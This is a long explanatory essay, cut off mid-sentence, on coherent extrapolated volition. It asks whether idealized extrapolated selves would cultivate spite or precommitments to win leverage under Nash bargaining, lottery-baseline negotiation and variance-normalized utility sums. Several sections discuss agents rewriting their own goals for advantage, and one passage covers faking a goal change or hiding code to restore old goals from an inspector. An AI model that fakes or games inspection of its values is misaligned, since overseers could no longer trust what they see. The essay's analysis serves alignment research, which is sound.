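# Whether extrapolated selves would adopt extreme commitments to gain bargaining leverage

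## How a person's values would reach the AI's decision

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI safety researcher, proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the goal for a very powerful AI, once its builders know how to give it a goal of their choosing. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, and act on that rather than simply carry out their stated orders. People would probably still disagree about a good deal, so later versions add a procedure for settling disagreements. The best-known procedure is a form of bargaining.

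In bargaining, a party who refuses every offer short of a large demand, or who would rather wreck the deal than give way, can get more than a reasonable party does. One hope for CEV is that idealization removes such positions, because a wiser person would not want to hold others to ransom. The reply is that a wiser person would also understand the bargaining rule, and might therefore adopt such a position. This argument has no canonical text. Its parts are scattered across Yudkowsky's writings, blog discussions from 2009 onwards and bargaining theory, and some of the links between them are inferences that none of these writers explicitly drew.

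A person's values reach the AI's decision in three stages. The first stage is the present person, with their current beliefs, wishes and grudges. The AI then computes that person's extrapolated self, an idealized version with more knowledge, better reasoning and better self-control. Finally, an aggregation rule combines the wishes of billions of extrapolated selves into one decision. The living person takes no part in the last two stages. A safeguard at one stage may not stop a stance adopted for bargaining advantage at a later stage, so it matters where such a stance first appears.

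### The extrapolated self

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. It is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not his volition, Yudkowsky's word for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. This case is easy because learning where the diamond is would hardly change Fred. It would be harder to work out how Fred would want someone to program an AI if he were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of computers. The AI would have to model years of learning and moral reflection, and today's Fred might not recognise the person he would become.

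In the 2004 definition, the AI acts on what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". The third condition can rule out wishes that extra knowledge would leave in place. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but an inspection of Fred's mind shows that he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The fourth condition requires the AI to model how people influence one another, including whatever makes them nicer, because nobody grows up in isolation.

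Yudkowsky adds that a person's volition should include only the desires that the person would want it to include. This condition and the Steve example are the paper's best support for the hope that idealization removes stances held for bargaining advantage. But both filters depend on what the person would endorse, so they remove a stance only if its holder would be content to lose it.

*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, gives a later and stronger formulation. The AI does roughly what existing humans would want if they "knew everything the AI knew", could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly, and "had better self-control or self-modification ability". It does so only to the extent that most of them would want the same things. Yudkowsky considers this form of CEV far too difficult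 for a first attempt, so it is a target for a later AI, after a first one that carries out limited tasks.

The clauses about knowledge and self-modification matter most for what follows. Their purpose on Arbital is to correct ignorance and self-deception. Someone who campaigns against green shoes out of what he takes to be goodness of heart might see a printout of his own emotions, find a lot of bitterness towards the people who wear them, and change his mind. A consequence for bargaining can also be inferred from the clauses' wording. An AI of this kind would know its own design, so a self who knows everything the AI knows would know the aggregation rule and could work out which positions do well under it. A self who can modify itself could also take up such a position permanently, whereas an ordinary person might bluff for a while and then give in. The entry includes a hedge about self-control,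 because it is unclear which parts of a self ought to control which others, and much depends on how a designer would resolve that.

### From many selves to one decision

In Yudkowsky's 2004 paper, the AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes "cohere", with no bargaining between them. Coherence depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a muddled, minor preference of 60 per cent. The AI needs broader agreement to steer towards a specific outcome than to prevent one. It should leave people alone where they simply differ, as over pizza toppings.

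The bargaining came from work on a different problem, how one person should act when unsure which moral theory is true. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, suggested imagining a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability (Bostrom 2009, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*). The delegates trade support across issues and then vote. Bostrom and his colleague Toby Ord added that the delegates should believe a lottery settles each vote, so that an action with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of happening, though in fact the action with the most votes always wins. This belief gives a bloc with 51 per cent of the votes a reason to bargain with the other 49 per cent. In Bostrom's example, a person gives 90 per cent probability to egoism and 10 per cent to utilitarianism. The parliament would have this person live mostly selfishly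 but donate part of their income to research on existential risks, an issue on which the utilitarian delegates would use most of their influence.

*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 thread on the forum LessWrong, preserves two early comments on Bostrom's post that address threats. In one, Bostrom stipulated that the imaginary delegates "should not engage in blackmail", but admitted that he and Ord had not fully specified this. In the other, Yudkowsky said he thought the main issue was to configure delegates who do not negotiate quite like real agents. For example, none of them should "threaten to adopt an extremely negative policy in order to gain negotiating leverage" over the rest.

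That remark is the closest thing the argument has to a starting point, but Yudkowsky was commenting on delegates of moral theories. He said that a designer must exclude the threat, and did not predict what idealized people would do. Excluding threats is easy for moral theories, because their delegates are fictional and the designer can choose how they behave. But if a delegate represents an actual person who would make threats, a delegate who never makes them represents that person less faithfully.

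Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, carried the method over from theories to people in January 2010. He wanted an AI that serves a group without anyone having to decide how much one member's satisfaction counts against another's. He proposed building one AI for each member, giving it that member's utility function (a numerical measure of how much the member wants each outcome), and setting a date for a lottery to pick which AI takes over the universe. Until then the AIs negotiate, with outside help to enforce their agreements. If they all reach a deal, it makes no difference which one wins. In *Value uncertainty and the singleton scenario*, Wei Dai (2010) also argued that if a single power controlling the whole world could not merge everyone's values, it could pick a person at random and use theirs, so each person should expect at least as much as that lottery would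 give them. The post's main example was a single choice between two projects by someone unsure of their own values. In the discussion below the post, Ord wrote that he and Bostrom would not use bargaining in that case, but would weight each possible value by its probability. If delegates were to decide such a case, he preferred using a random-dictator model, or letting them bargain over future decisions as well, to simple majority rule.

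In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is what each party gets, or is assumed to get, if talks fail. In Wei Dai's scheme it is the lottery, or random-dictator baseline, in which one party drawn by lot decides everything. If two people each value having the whole world at 1, half of it at 0.8 and none of it at 0, the lottery is worth 0.5 to each, so both gain by agreeing to split the world equally. But if one of them would use a win to make the other miserable, the lottery is worth less than 0.5 to the second person, who then has reason to concede more than half the world to avoid it.

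When a commenter objected that an AI's values might affect its bargaining power, Wei Dai agreed. He quoted Yudkowsky's remark about the threatening delegate and added that people whose values leave them open to such threats might have less power than others. He later suggested a minimum utility for each delegate as a possible remedy. Other baselines are possible besides the lottery. One participant in the 2014 thread thought the lottery was the natural baseline for moral theories, while another suggested starting from the worst outcome for each theory, or from the conduct of an ordinary decent person.

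The idea of applying the parliament to CEV comes from Arbital, which uses it to show that a minority need not fear being outvoted on what it cares about most. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world run by a superintelligence, so a small group that strongly objects could use its influence on that issue and win. Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) names the combination Parliamentarian CEV and defines it more precisely. Delegates of billions of extrapolated people negotiate as if votes were settled by lottery, and they vote only once, on which successor AI to build. A series of separate votes could leave the AI preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, a result Cederborg takes from Newberry and Ord's *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* (2021), the first full write-up of Bostrom's idea. Dropping the imagined lottery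 would be no improvement, because any majority, however narrow, could then do whatever it liked to everyone else.

Cederborg objected that a few fanatics who want everyone else to suffer would gain enormous influence under this design, because the others would concede almost anything to avoid the chance of a fanatic winning. Yudkowsky accepted the point in a 2023 note added to the Arbital entry, and agreed that negotiation should not start from a random-dictator baseline. Cederborg has since judged that Parliamentarian CEV is probably no longer being considered as a goal for any real project. It is still the most definite account of how extrapolated people might bargain, so it is the natural test case. Both men limited the objection to sincere fanatics. Cederborg's fanatics hold a "non strategic" position, and Yudkowsky's note concerns agents who want to ruin things for others "genuinely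 and not as a negotiating tactic". This leaves open what would happen to people who start out with no such wish and find that having one would benefit them.

### Stances held for what they win

A family quarrel shows how that can happen. Nora and Paul inherit a house. If they cannot agree on how to share it, a court will order an auction, and the costs will use up most of the house's value. Paul would be content with half but would like three quarters.

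He could bluff by telling Nora that he prefers the auction to an even split, but an AI that reads values directly from minds would detect the bluff. It would also detect the kind of exaggeration that one commenter on Wei Dai's scheme described, in which a person who wants 6 units of something programs their AI to want 12 and then trades the surplus for concessions.

Paul has better options than bluffing. He could sign a contract to pay a friend more than the house is worth if he ever accepts less than three quarters. This precommitment would bind his future conduct without changing his values. He would still prefer half the house to an auction, but he could no longer afford to accept it. Or he could spend the winter rereading old letters and dwelling on every childhood slight, until he would rather lose the whole house than see Nora get half. This would be a rewritten value, a change in what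 he wants for its own sake, and an inspection of his mind in the spring would find a sincere preference for the auction. Another commenter on Wei Dai's scheme pointed out that reading people's true preferences gives no protection against people who rewrite them strategically. The method is slow for Paul and may fail, but it might be quick for an extrapolated self with the powers in Arbital's definition.

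An extreme stance here is a rewritten value or a precommitment of this sort that makes its holder refuse, or threaten to wreck, any outcome short of a high demand. The stance is tactical if Paul holds it because of what it wins him. Suppose instead that Paul nursed their mother for ten years and has always believed he was due three quarters of the house. He makes the same demand and Nora faces the same auction, but his conviction is genuine, since he would hold it even if it won him nothing. Rewritten values blur the line, because by spring the resentful Paul would also keep his view at a loss. They count here as tactical because he adopted them for what they would win him. Telling a tactical stance from a genuine one therefore requires knowing how its holder came to hold it, not just whether he means it.

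In the autumn Paul had no extreme stance. An examiner who checked his values then for spite or blackmail would have passed him. If extrapolated selves are like Paul, most people could likewise be harmless now and become dangerous only once their extrapolated selves have learned the aggregation rule and gained the power to change themselves. The questions are whether an extrapolated self who knows the rule would in fact take up an extreme stance, and whether anything done to the present person's values before extrapolation, such as screening out the objectionable ones, could prevent it.

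## What an extreme stance wins under different rules

What an extrapolated self could gain from an extreme stance depends on the aggregation rule, just as what Paul could gain from his resentment depends on the procedure that divides the house. Nash bargaining rewards people who refuse modest offers. Negotiation with a lottery as the fallback rewards people who would do harm if they won it. One way of adding up utilities rewards people who care about only one outcome. A gain here means a gain by the values a person held before taking the stance, because only those values could give the person a reason to take it.

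### Refusing modest offers in Nash bargaining

John Nash proposed the best-known bargaining rule in 1950. It picks the deal that maximizes the product of the parties' gains, where each party's gain is their utility from the deal minus their utility at the disagreement point. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) distinguishes using such a rule to predict what rational bargainers will agree on from using it to guide an arbitrator. An AI that applied the rule to extrapolated selves would be an arbitrator with very good information about their values.

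Suppose that A and B are dividing one unit of a resource. Each values a share in proportion to its size, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. If A gets x, the product of the gains is x(1 − x), which is largest when x is one half. Now suppose that A comes to regard any share below a threshold tA as worse than no deal, and B does the same with a threshold tB. A's gain becomes x − tA and B's becomes 1 − x − tB. The product is largest when these are equal, so

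A's share = (1 + tA − tB) / 2

as long as the thresholds do not add up to more than one. If A's threshold is 0.6 and B's is 0, A gets 0.8. In effect, A first receives the 0.6 that makes a deal worth having, and then the two split the remaining 0.4 equally. The advantage does not come from a quirk of Nash's formula. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, a standard alternative that gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain they could hope for, produces the same division here.

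Spite can give a party a threshold. If A minds each bit that goes to B one and a half times as much as A enjoys getting the same amount, A's utility from a share x is x − 1.5(1 − x), which is zero when x is 0.6. If Paul came to resent Nora's share by that much after a winter of rereading old letters, and an auction would leave them both with nothing, he would get four fifths of the house under the Nash rule.

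A precommitment at the same level would win A less. If a contract stops A from accepting less than 0.6 but doesn't change A's values, A still counts the whole 0.6 as a gain. The product x(1 − x) falls as x rises above one half, so the rule gives A the lowest share the contract permits, 0.6. A would need a contract that ruled out anything below 0.8 to get 0.8.

B can use the same tactic. The table gives the shares when each party either keeps a threshold of 0 or rewrites their values to adopt one of 0.6.

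| | B keeps 0 | B adopts 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps 0** | A 0.5, B 0.5 | A 0.2, B 0.8 |
| **A adopts 0.6** | A 0.8, B 0.2 | No deal: both get nothing |

With a free choice of thresholds, B's best answer to 0.6 is 0.4. That leaves nothing to split, so A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4, twice what B would get by staying reasonable. The best answer to any threshold is to claim whatever is left of the unit, and each party then gets exactly their threshold. Every pair of thresholds that adds up to one is therefore stable, meaning that neither party could do better by changing theirs alone. Examples are 0.5 against 0.5 and 0.99 against 0.01. A pair in which both insist on everything and get nothing is also stable, because neither would gain by backing down alone. A party who can fix a threshold before the other chooses has a large advantage.

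Choosing thresholds is therefore a demand game, in which each side names a payoff and gets it if the two demands are compatible. Nash studied a version in 1953 in which incompatible demands still had some chance of success. Kıbrıs reports that as that chance shrinks towards zero, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution, which in this example is an even split. The economist Rasmusen also gets an even split from a model in which a tougher stance gradually raises the risk of breakdown, because whoever has the larger share has more to lose. Both results depend on some uncertainty about whether a given demand will prevent a deal. Extrapolated selves who could read one another's values exactly might have no such uncertainty, and could set their thresholds right at the limit.

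### What economists know about misrepresented values

Economists have mostly studied people who misreport their values rather than people who change them. The calculation is the same in both cases, because the rule is applied to the misreported or changed values, and the person judges the result by their original ones.

Kıbrıs gives the example of a country negotiating with the European Union over the tariff it will charge on European goods while it prepares to join. The country wants a high tariff and the Union a low one. If the country is averse to risk and admits it, the Nash rule sets the tariff at a third of the maximum. If it pretends to be indifferent to risk, the tariff is half the maximum. The rule gives less to a risk-averse party, so both sides do best to appear willing to take risks.

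This kind of dishonesty can be fairly harmless. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) shows that when two people divide a single good under the Nash rule, each does best to claim the least risk aversion the rule allows, whatever the other does, so they end up with equal shares. With several goods, people can also lie about which ones they prefer. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) shows that the stable outcomes then include the ones two people would reach by trading at market prices from equal incomes. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extends this result to any number of people, provided everyone prefers having some of every good to going without any one of them.

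These theorems cover only lies in which people still claim that more is always better and that they are not fond of risk. In the division problems of Crawford, Varian and Sobel, where both people get nothing if they fail to agree, nobody can claim that a small share is worse than none. This rules out the threshold stance, so the theorems do not show that extrapolated selves free to adopt it would reach a fair outcome.

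Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, removed part of the restriction, arguing that someone prepared to lie about their utility has no reason to make only risk-averse claims. There is then no longer a single fair outcome. In one example, the first person gets a third of the goods if both report honestly, and half if both may lie but must still claim to be risk-averse. Without that requirement, any share from a quarter to a half can be stable, whoever commits first can choose among these outcomes, and claims that are too greedy can prevent agreement. The threshold game has the same features, although Gómez's bargainers only misreport what they want.

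Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gave a more general result in *Lying in negotiations*. It applies to every bargaining rule that depends only on the two parties' utilities and the disagreement point. If B is honest and A knows B's values, A can get any outcome that the rule would choose for B and some possible partner by claiming that partner's values. A self who knew everything the AI knew would know the other side's values, so it would meet Armstrong's main condition when bargaining with anyone who had not also changed their values.

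Despite this result, a lottery that picks one person to decide everything is strategy-proof, meaning that no one gains by presenting values other than their own. A can still change what happens by lying, but only by making A's own win less valuable. Armstrong suspected that only variants of this lottery are strategy-proof, and noted that they leave little room for gains from trade, such as an agreed split of the world.

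### Threatening harm from a lottery baseline

Wei Dai's scheme and Parliamentarian CEV are meant to recover those gains by letting people negotiate, with the lottery as the disagreement point. The procedure is then no longer strategy-proof, because what A would do after winning the lottery affects how much everyone else will concede to avoid it.

Cederborg's fanatics show how large the concessions to an extreme group can be. In the thought experiment in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, they regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to inflict the maximum punishment on them. Because of the imagined lottery, even a few votes for this punishment look dangerous to the other delegates. The fanatics would trade a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. The other delegates also prefer the lesser punishment to a small risk of the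 maximum one, so most of them vote for it.

The lesser punishment can still be atrocious. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10^15 minds for each heretic, designs them to matter as much as possible to that heretic, and torments them for 10^15 subjective years. The bargain works as long as the AI can think of something far worse. Very few fanatics are needed, because a worse maximum punishment makes up for a lower chance that it happens.

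Yudkowsky put numbers on the problem in his 2023 note on Arbital. He calls agents of this sort "spoilants", meaning agents who want the reverse of what others want, or whose aims happen to produce the worst results for them. Their power depends on what he calls negative skew: the resources that could make someone's life better by 1 unit could make it worse by 100. Let a future in which the other 99 per cent of people get nothing be worth 0 to them, heaven +1 and hell −100. If 1 per cent of people would create hell for everyone else, and the rest agree on what heaven would be, the lottery is worth

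0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to the 99 per cent. That is slightly worse than nothing, so they would hand over the whole future to be rid of the risk.

The calculation generalizes if the value of the future to the 99 per cent is proportional to the share of resources they keep. If a fraction p of people would create a hell worth −H, the rest would concede up to p(1 + H) of the resources. With p at 1 per cent, they would concede 1 per cent if a win for the small group left them with nothing, about half if it meant a hell worth −50, and everything if the hell were worth −100. With a hell worth −1,000, the lottery is worth about −9 to them, so, like Cederborg's heretics, they would accept a future much worse than nothing.

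Cederborg and Yudkowsky were describing people with a genuine wish to harm, but the formula does not depend on why anyone holds a wish. Suppose the 1 per cent are ordinary selves who, if they won, would keep everything for themselves but hurt no one. The others would concede about 1 per cent of the future to them. Now suppose these selves learn the rule and adopt the stance "hell unless we get everything", either by coming to want it or by binding themselves to carry it out. The others would then concede everything, although nobody started out as a fanatic.

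The change gives the 1 per cent leverage only if it involves harm. If they refused any deal short of everything but still planned no harm, the lottery would be worth 0.99 to the others, who would have no reason to give up more than 1 per cent. The others could make a deal among themselves and leave the stubborn group with its small chance of winning. Under the Nash rule where everyone gets nothing if they disagree, each party has a veto, so stubbornness alone is enough to gain leverage.

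In Wei Dai's scheme the lottery is real, so a group that made this threat would have a 1 per cent chance of having to carry it out if talks failed. In Parliamentarian CEV the delegates only believe there is a lottery. Any united majority would outvote the 1 per cent voting for hell, so the group's power comes entirely from that false belief.

If a second 1 per cent adopts the same stance, the lottery is worth 0.98 − 2 = −1.02 to the remaining 98 per cent, and no deal can give everything to both groups. The 98 per cent could still satisfy one group by giving it everything, but they would remain exposed to the other, so their prospects would improve only from −1.02 to −1. If each group demanded half, both could be satisfied, but nothing would be left for anyone else. As with the thresholds, demands are compatible only if they add up to no more than the whole. If every 1 per cent of humanity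 adopted the stance on its own behalf, each group would face a 99 per cent chance of hell, and the lottery would be worth about −99 to each.

### Caring about one thing when utilities are added up

The AI could aggregate preferences without any bargaining, by adding up everyone's utilities and choosing the option with the highest total. This requires a common scale, because people's choices do not reveal whether one person's utility of 10 is larger than another's. Without a common scale, anyone could dominate the total by multiplying their own utilities by a billion.

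In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord examined several ways of setting the scale to give each person, or each moral theory, an "equal say". They worried about fanatical theories, such as one that forbids lying unless the lie saves 10^100 lives. If this theory is compared with utilitarianism in the obvious way, someone who gives it a probability of one in a million would still almost never be allowed to lie. They tentatively favoured variance normalization, which rescales everyone's utilities until the variances are equal. Variance measures how widely a person's utilities are spread around their average across all the options.

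Under this method, people can gain influence by changing the pattern of their ratings, but not by multiplying them all by the same number. For example, suppose Ann and Ben rate a million options of equal weight. Ann rates one option at 1 and the rest at 0, while Ben rates half at 1 and half at 0. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 0.001 for Ann's ratings and 0.5 for Ben's. To bring both up to 1, the AI must multiply Ann's ratings by 1,000 and Ben's by 2. Choosing Ann's favorite option then adds 1,000 to the total, while choosing an option Ben dislikes over one he likes subtracts only 2. About 500 people with ratings like Ben's would have to dislike Ann's option and like the same alternative to offset her rating.

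Ann's taste could be genuine. But suppose she started out like Ben, liking half the options, and then trained herself to care about only one. Her influence over whether that option wins would be 500 times greater. Dreading one option would work equally well. If she rated it at −1 and the rest at 0, she could block it against the wishes of nearly 500 people. Her stance is extreme because she has made every outcome short of her demand equally worthless to herself, even though she threatens nobody and has no deal to refuse.

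In exchange, she loses any say over the other 999,999 options. Equal variance in effect gives each person a fixed amount of influence, which they can spread over many options or concentrate on one. Someone who had no idea which options were close to winning would do well to spread it in proportion to how much they cared about each, but someone who knew everyone else's totals could put it all on the best option within reach. This may explain a remark in Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which describes earlier work with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill. Armstrong wrote that Cotton-Barratt had shown the variance method to be resistant to strategic distortion in certain circumstances, if a given utility function did not "know" what the others would be, though Armstrong admitted that he did not fully understand the point. A self with the AI's knowledge would know the other utility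 functions. Armstrong also noted that any method of this kind is vulnerable to lying if it avoids both dictatorship and waste, where waste means choosing an outcome when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody.

How much Ann gains depends heavily on how the designer counts options. If the list contained a second copy of her prized option, she would outweigh about 350 people instead of 500. If options like it made up 1 per cent of the total weight, she would outweigh only 5. Armstrong raised the related worry that adding duplicate options changes the scale under the variance method. Duplicates have no such effect under the simpler zero-one method, which gives everyone's best option a 1 and everyone's worst a 0. Under that method, Ann would count for no more than Ben. People could still gain by exaggerating, such as by rating an acceptable compromise at 1 instead of 0.7 when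 their favourite had no chance.

In *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, Sobel studied misreporting under a rule that adds up normalized utilities, and again found that trading from equal incomes is among the stable outcomes. As in the bargaining case, the people are dividing goods and must claim that more is always better and that they are not fond of risk, so the result does not cover someone like Ann, who is choosing among whole futures and cares about only one.

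Clashes between stances do less damage here than in bargaining, because the AI would still choose the option with the highest total if Ann and a neighbour each came to prize a different one. If they settled on the same option, they would outweigh about a thousand people like Ben, so selves who understood the rule would have reason to look for allies and prize an option they could share. At worst, Ann gets an outcome she had no part in choosing, whereas under the Nash rule two parties with incompatible thresholds both get nothing.

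## The case that extrapolated selves would adopt extreme stances

An extreme stance can win its holder more under several aggregation rules. That leaves open whether an extrapolated self would actually adopt one. The case for thinking so has five premises:

1. The extrapolated self knows the aggregation rule.
2. The outcome under the rule depends on what the self wants, or on what it has bound itself to do.
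3. The self can change what it wants, or bind itself.
4. Judged by the values it already has, the self would get a better outcome by adopting an extreme stance.
5. The self does what it expects to serve its existing values best.

If all five hold, the self adopts an extreme stance. Nobody appears to have published the argument in this form. Arbital's definition supports the claims about knowledge and self-modification, and the rules described above all depend on what people want. The claim that the change would benefit the self is harder to establish, because it conflicts with a common view of how rational agents treat their own goals and depends on whether the other parties would give in.

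An extrapolated self is a computation inside the AI, so it can adopt a stance that no living person holds. If learning the rule would lead a person to cultivate a hatred or take a vow, then that person's extrapolated self has the hatred or the vow, and the AI uses it as an input to the rule.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* lists the abilities to make credible commitments and to self-modify among the features of machine intelligence that may transform how agents deal with each other. An extrapolated self could have both abilities, since it would be a human mind computed by a machine.

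### Why a rational agent might change its own goals

The obvious objection is that rational agents protect their goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, argues that almost all advanced AI systems would guard their utility functions against modification. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists being made to care about checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. By the same reasoning, an extrapolated self who loves its neighbours should refuse to learn to hate them, since hatred would lead it to treat them worse.

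In a 2008 talk, however, Omohundro described three exceptions (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). Two matter little here: an agent might have a goal that is about its own utility function, or might need to free up the memory that stores it. Omohundro credited the third to Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk. In a conflict, an agent may gain by adding to its utility function a desire to retaliate even when doing so harms the agent, and then showing the new function to its opponent. A rival that would otherwise have attacked, knowing that retaliation would do the agent more harm than good, now expects retaliation and stays away. If the deterrent works, the agent is better off by its original goals and never has to retaliate.

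An agent judges any proposed change to its goals by the goals it has now. It usually has reason to reject the change, because a future self with other aims would neglect its current goals. But it has reason to accept if the way others respond would more than make up for that neglect. So the drive to protect one's goals does not refute the argument that extrapolated selves would adopt extreme stances, although it does mean that a self would need a good reason to change and would want to change as little as possible.

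Omohundro thought such situations unusual, and *Rational agents have universal drives* calls them "rare and artificial". Its examples include a very poor system that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that agrees to new goals because they preserve some of its old ones. Such situations may well be rare for a chess robot, since most of what happens to it does not depend on what anyone thinks it wants. But an extrapolated self is always in one, because it can get what it wants only through a procedure that inspects its values and acts on them.

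The parallel is limited because Omohundro was describing how artificial agents might deter attacks, and did not discuss extrapolated people or attempts to win a larger share. A visible taste for revenge could serve either purpose, but deterrence only requires an attacker to hold back, while winning a larger share requires others to give something up.

### Three conditions for a change of goals

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, generalized Omohundro's exception into an account of when an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would change its own goals. The AGI must expect the change to leave it better off as measured by its old utility function. That expectation is enough to make it want the change, but they think it will seldom arise unless the AGI cares how other agents will treat it and those agents can observe at least part of its utility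 function.

An extrapolated self depends on others about as much as any agent could. Miller and colleagues expect that an AGI which rapidly became the most powerful being in the universe would probably leave its goals alone, because it would not need anyone's cooperation. An extrapolated self, by contrast, has no resources and cannot act in the world, so its prospects in a negotiation depend on what the other delegates concede. When the AI simply adds up utilities, the self has nobody to persuade, but it depends on the AI instead of on other agents. Ann's taste for a single option helped her because the AI gave it more weight.

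An ordinary AGI has to make some effort to let others see its values. Miller and colleagues suggest that it could show others its code, or that a group of AGIs could submit to a program that reveals their utility functions and nothing else. An AGI's behaviour also gives others evidence of its goals. An AI that reads values directly from minds doesn't need an inspection program. If that AI applies a bargaining rule itself, such as Nash's, nobody else needs to see the values. If delegates negotiate instead, they need to see one another's values or trust the AI's report of them, which would not be difficult for delegates who know everything the AI knows.

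Miller and colleagues argue that the remaining condition, a gain by the old utility function, can be met because the best course of action sometimes includes changing that function. This can look contradictory, because if Paul already behaves in the way that best serves his current values, wanting something else could not make his behaviour any better by those values. But the change can matter apart from the behaviour it causes. They imagine a villain with a gun and a brain scanner who will kill you and destroy everything you value unless your utility function changes. Acting as though it had changed would not help, because the villain would see on the scanner that it had not.

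An AI that reads people's values resembles the scanner, except that no villain is involved. Paul cannot get three quarters of the house by acting like a resentful brother, because the AI looks at his values rather than his behaviour. Miller and colleagues point out that an agent would do even better if it could fake the change, since it would get the better treatment and keep its goals. Accurate reading removes that option, so anyone who still wants the advantage must actually change their values.

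They also consider an agent that really changes but hides a computer virus near its code to restore the old goals later. A thorough inspection would presumably find such a virus in an extrapolated self. But the self may not need one, because Parliamentarian CEV holds a single vote, after which the altered self has nothing left to decide. Only the living people, who never changed, experience the result.

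The commenter on Wei Dai's post who warned of strategic rewriting added that the future self may be unhappy about it, but the present self gets what it wants and does not necessarily have to care. This is doubtful for ordinary people, since most care about their future selves and few can change their desires at will. Extrapolation weakens both obstacles, because it gives the self more control over its desires and because the being that acquires the hatred is different from the one that benefits from it.

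Miller and colleagues expect an AGI to benefit from some changes to itself that help in negotiation. In their example, a version of the threshold game above, an agent comes to find any share of $100 below $80 terrible. But they are very uncertain how an AGI would change itself to gain an advantage in negotiation, since that depends on which negotiations it expects and what it learns about them. Their conditions are better evidence that an extrapolated self would change itself in some way than that it would turn to threats.

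### Rational irrationality

Extrapolation should make people reason better, but good reasoning can lead a person to become unreasonable. A wiser Paul might therefore wreck a deal that would benefit everyone, though this looks like bad reasoning because half a house is better than none. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) showed how good reasoning can have this effect with a story about a robbery, inspired by the economist Thomas Schelling's work on conflict.

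A robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open his safe within five minutes, or he will start shooting the man's children. The police are 15 minutes away. If the man hands over the gold, the robber has a reason to kill the whole family, because they could describe his car. If the man refuses, the robber may kill one child to show that he is serious. The man drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. Soon he is reeling about the room, telling the robber that he loves his children and asking him to kill them. Threats and torture no longer affect the man, so the robber can only flee.

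It was rational for the man to take the drug, although what he does under its influence is irrational. Parfit calls this rational irrationality. Similarly, an extrapolated self that reasons better won't necessarily take a more reasonable stance. It might agree that refusing a decent offer would be foolish, and still conclude that it would do well to become someone who refuses.

Parfit returned to the subject in a dispute with the philosopher David Gauthier, who held that if a disposition is in our interests, it is rational to act on it. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) replied that the act can still be irrational. In one version of the robbery story, the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The man's crazy acts then achieve nothing, because the robber already knows that threats are useless. If the man burns his manuscripts because he wants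 to preserve them, it is hard to call that rational. But Parfit and Gauthier agreed that a rational person would acquire the disposition, which is all the argument about extrapolated selves requires.

In another of Parfit's examples, which is closer to bargaining, people cannot deceive one another and never knowingly do what is worse for themselves. One of them becomes a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out threats, even when this harms them, and announces the change. If a joint project cannot go ahead without this person, they can demand the largest share of the benefits, and the others will agree because refusing would be worse for them. Other threat-fulfillers could enslave everyone else by threatening mutual destruction. Parfit's remedy is to become someone who ignores all threats. If enough people did so in advance, no one would gain by becoming a threat-fulfiller. Without that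 remedy, the threat-fulfiller gains because everyone else is transparent and self-interested. Extrapolated selves whose values are open to inspection would be very transparent too.

Self-knowledge might seem to make extreme stances harder to adopt. Parfit observes that it is hard to acquire a belief merely because it would be useful. If a dying man paid a hypnotist to make him believe that he was healthy, he would lose the belief as soon as he remembered the hypnotist. An extrapolated self would remember how it acquired its beliefs, so it would probably abandon a stance that rested on a convenient falsehood. If Paul had talked himself into thinking that Nora once stole from him, the AI's knowledge would correct that belief.

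Desires are less fragile than beliefs, because learning where a desire came from does not show it to be false. Parfit describes a writer, Kate, whose strongest desire is to make her books as good as possible. She often works until she is exhausted and depressed, which she thinks is irrational. But it would also be irrational for her to give up the desire, because her work would then bore her. She understands this and keeps the desire. An extrapolated self could likewise know that it had cultivated a hatred to gain an advantage and still keep hating, as long as the hatred did not depend on mistaken beliefs about its target.

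### When others can see what a person wants

Economists reached a similar conclusion when they asked whether competition weeds out people who pursue anything other than their own material payoff. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) models players who each have a true payoff and a disposition, such as altruism, spite or overconfidence, that makes them pursue something slightly different. The players see each other's dispositions and choose the actions that best serve what they want, but they receive their true payoffs. In almost every game, and for almost every family of dispositions, some degree of the disposition gives a player a higher true payoff than having none.

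The proof rests on a simple observation. A small change in a player's disposition affects that player's true payoff through two channels:

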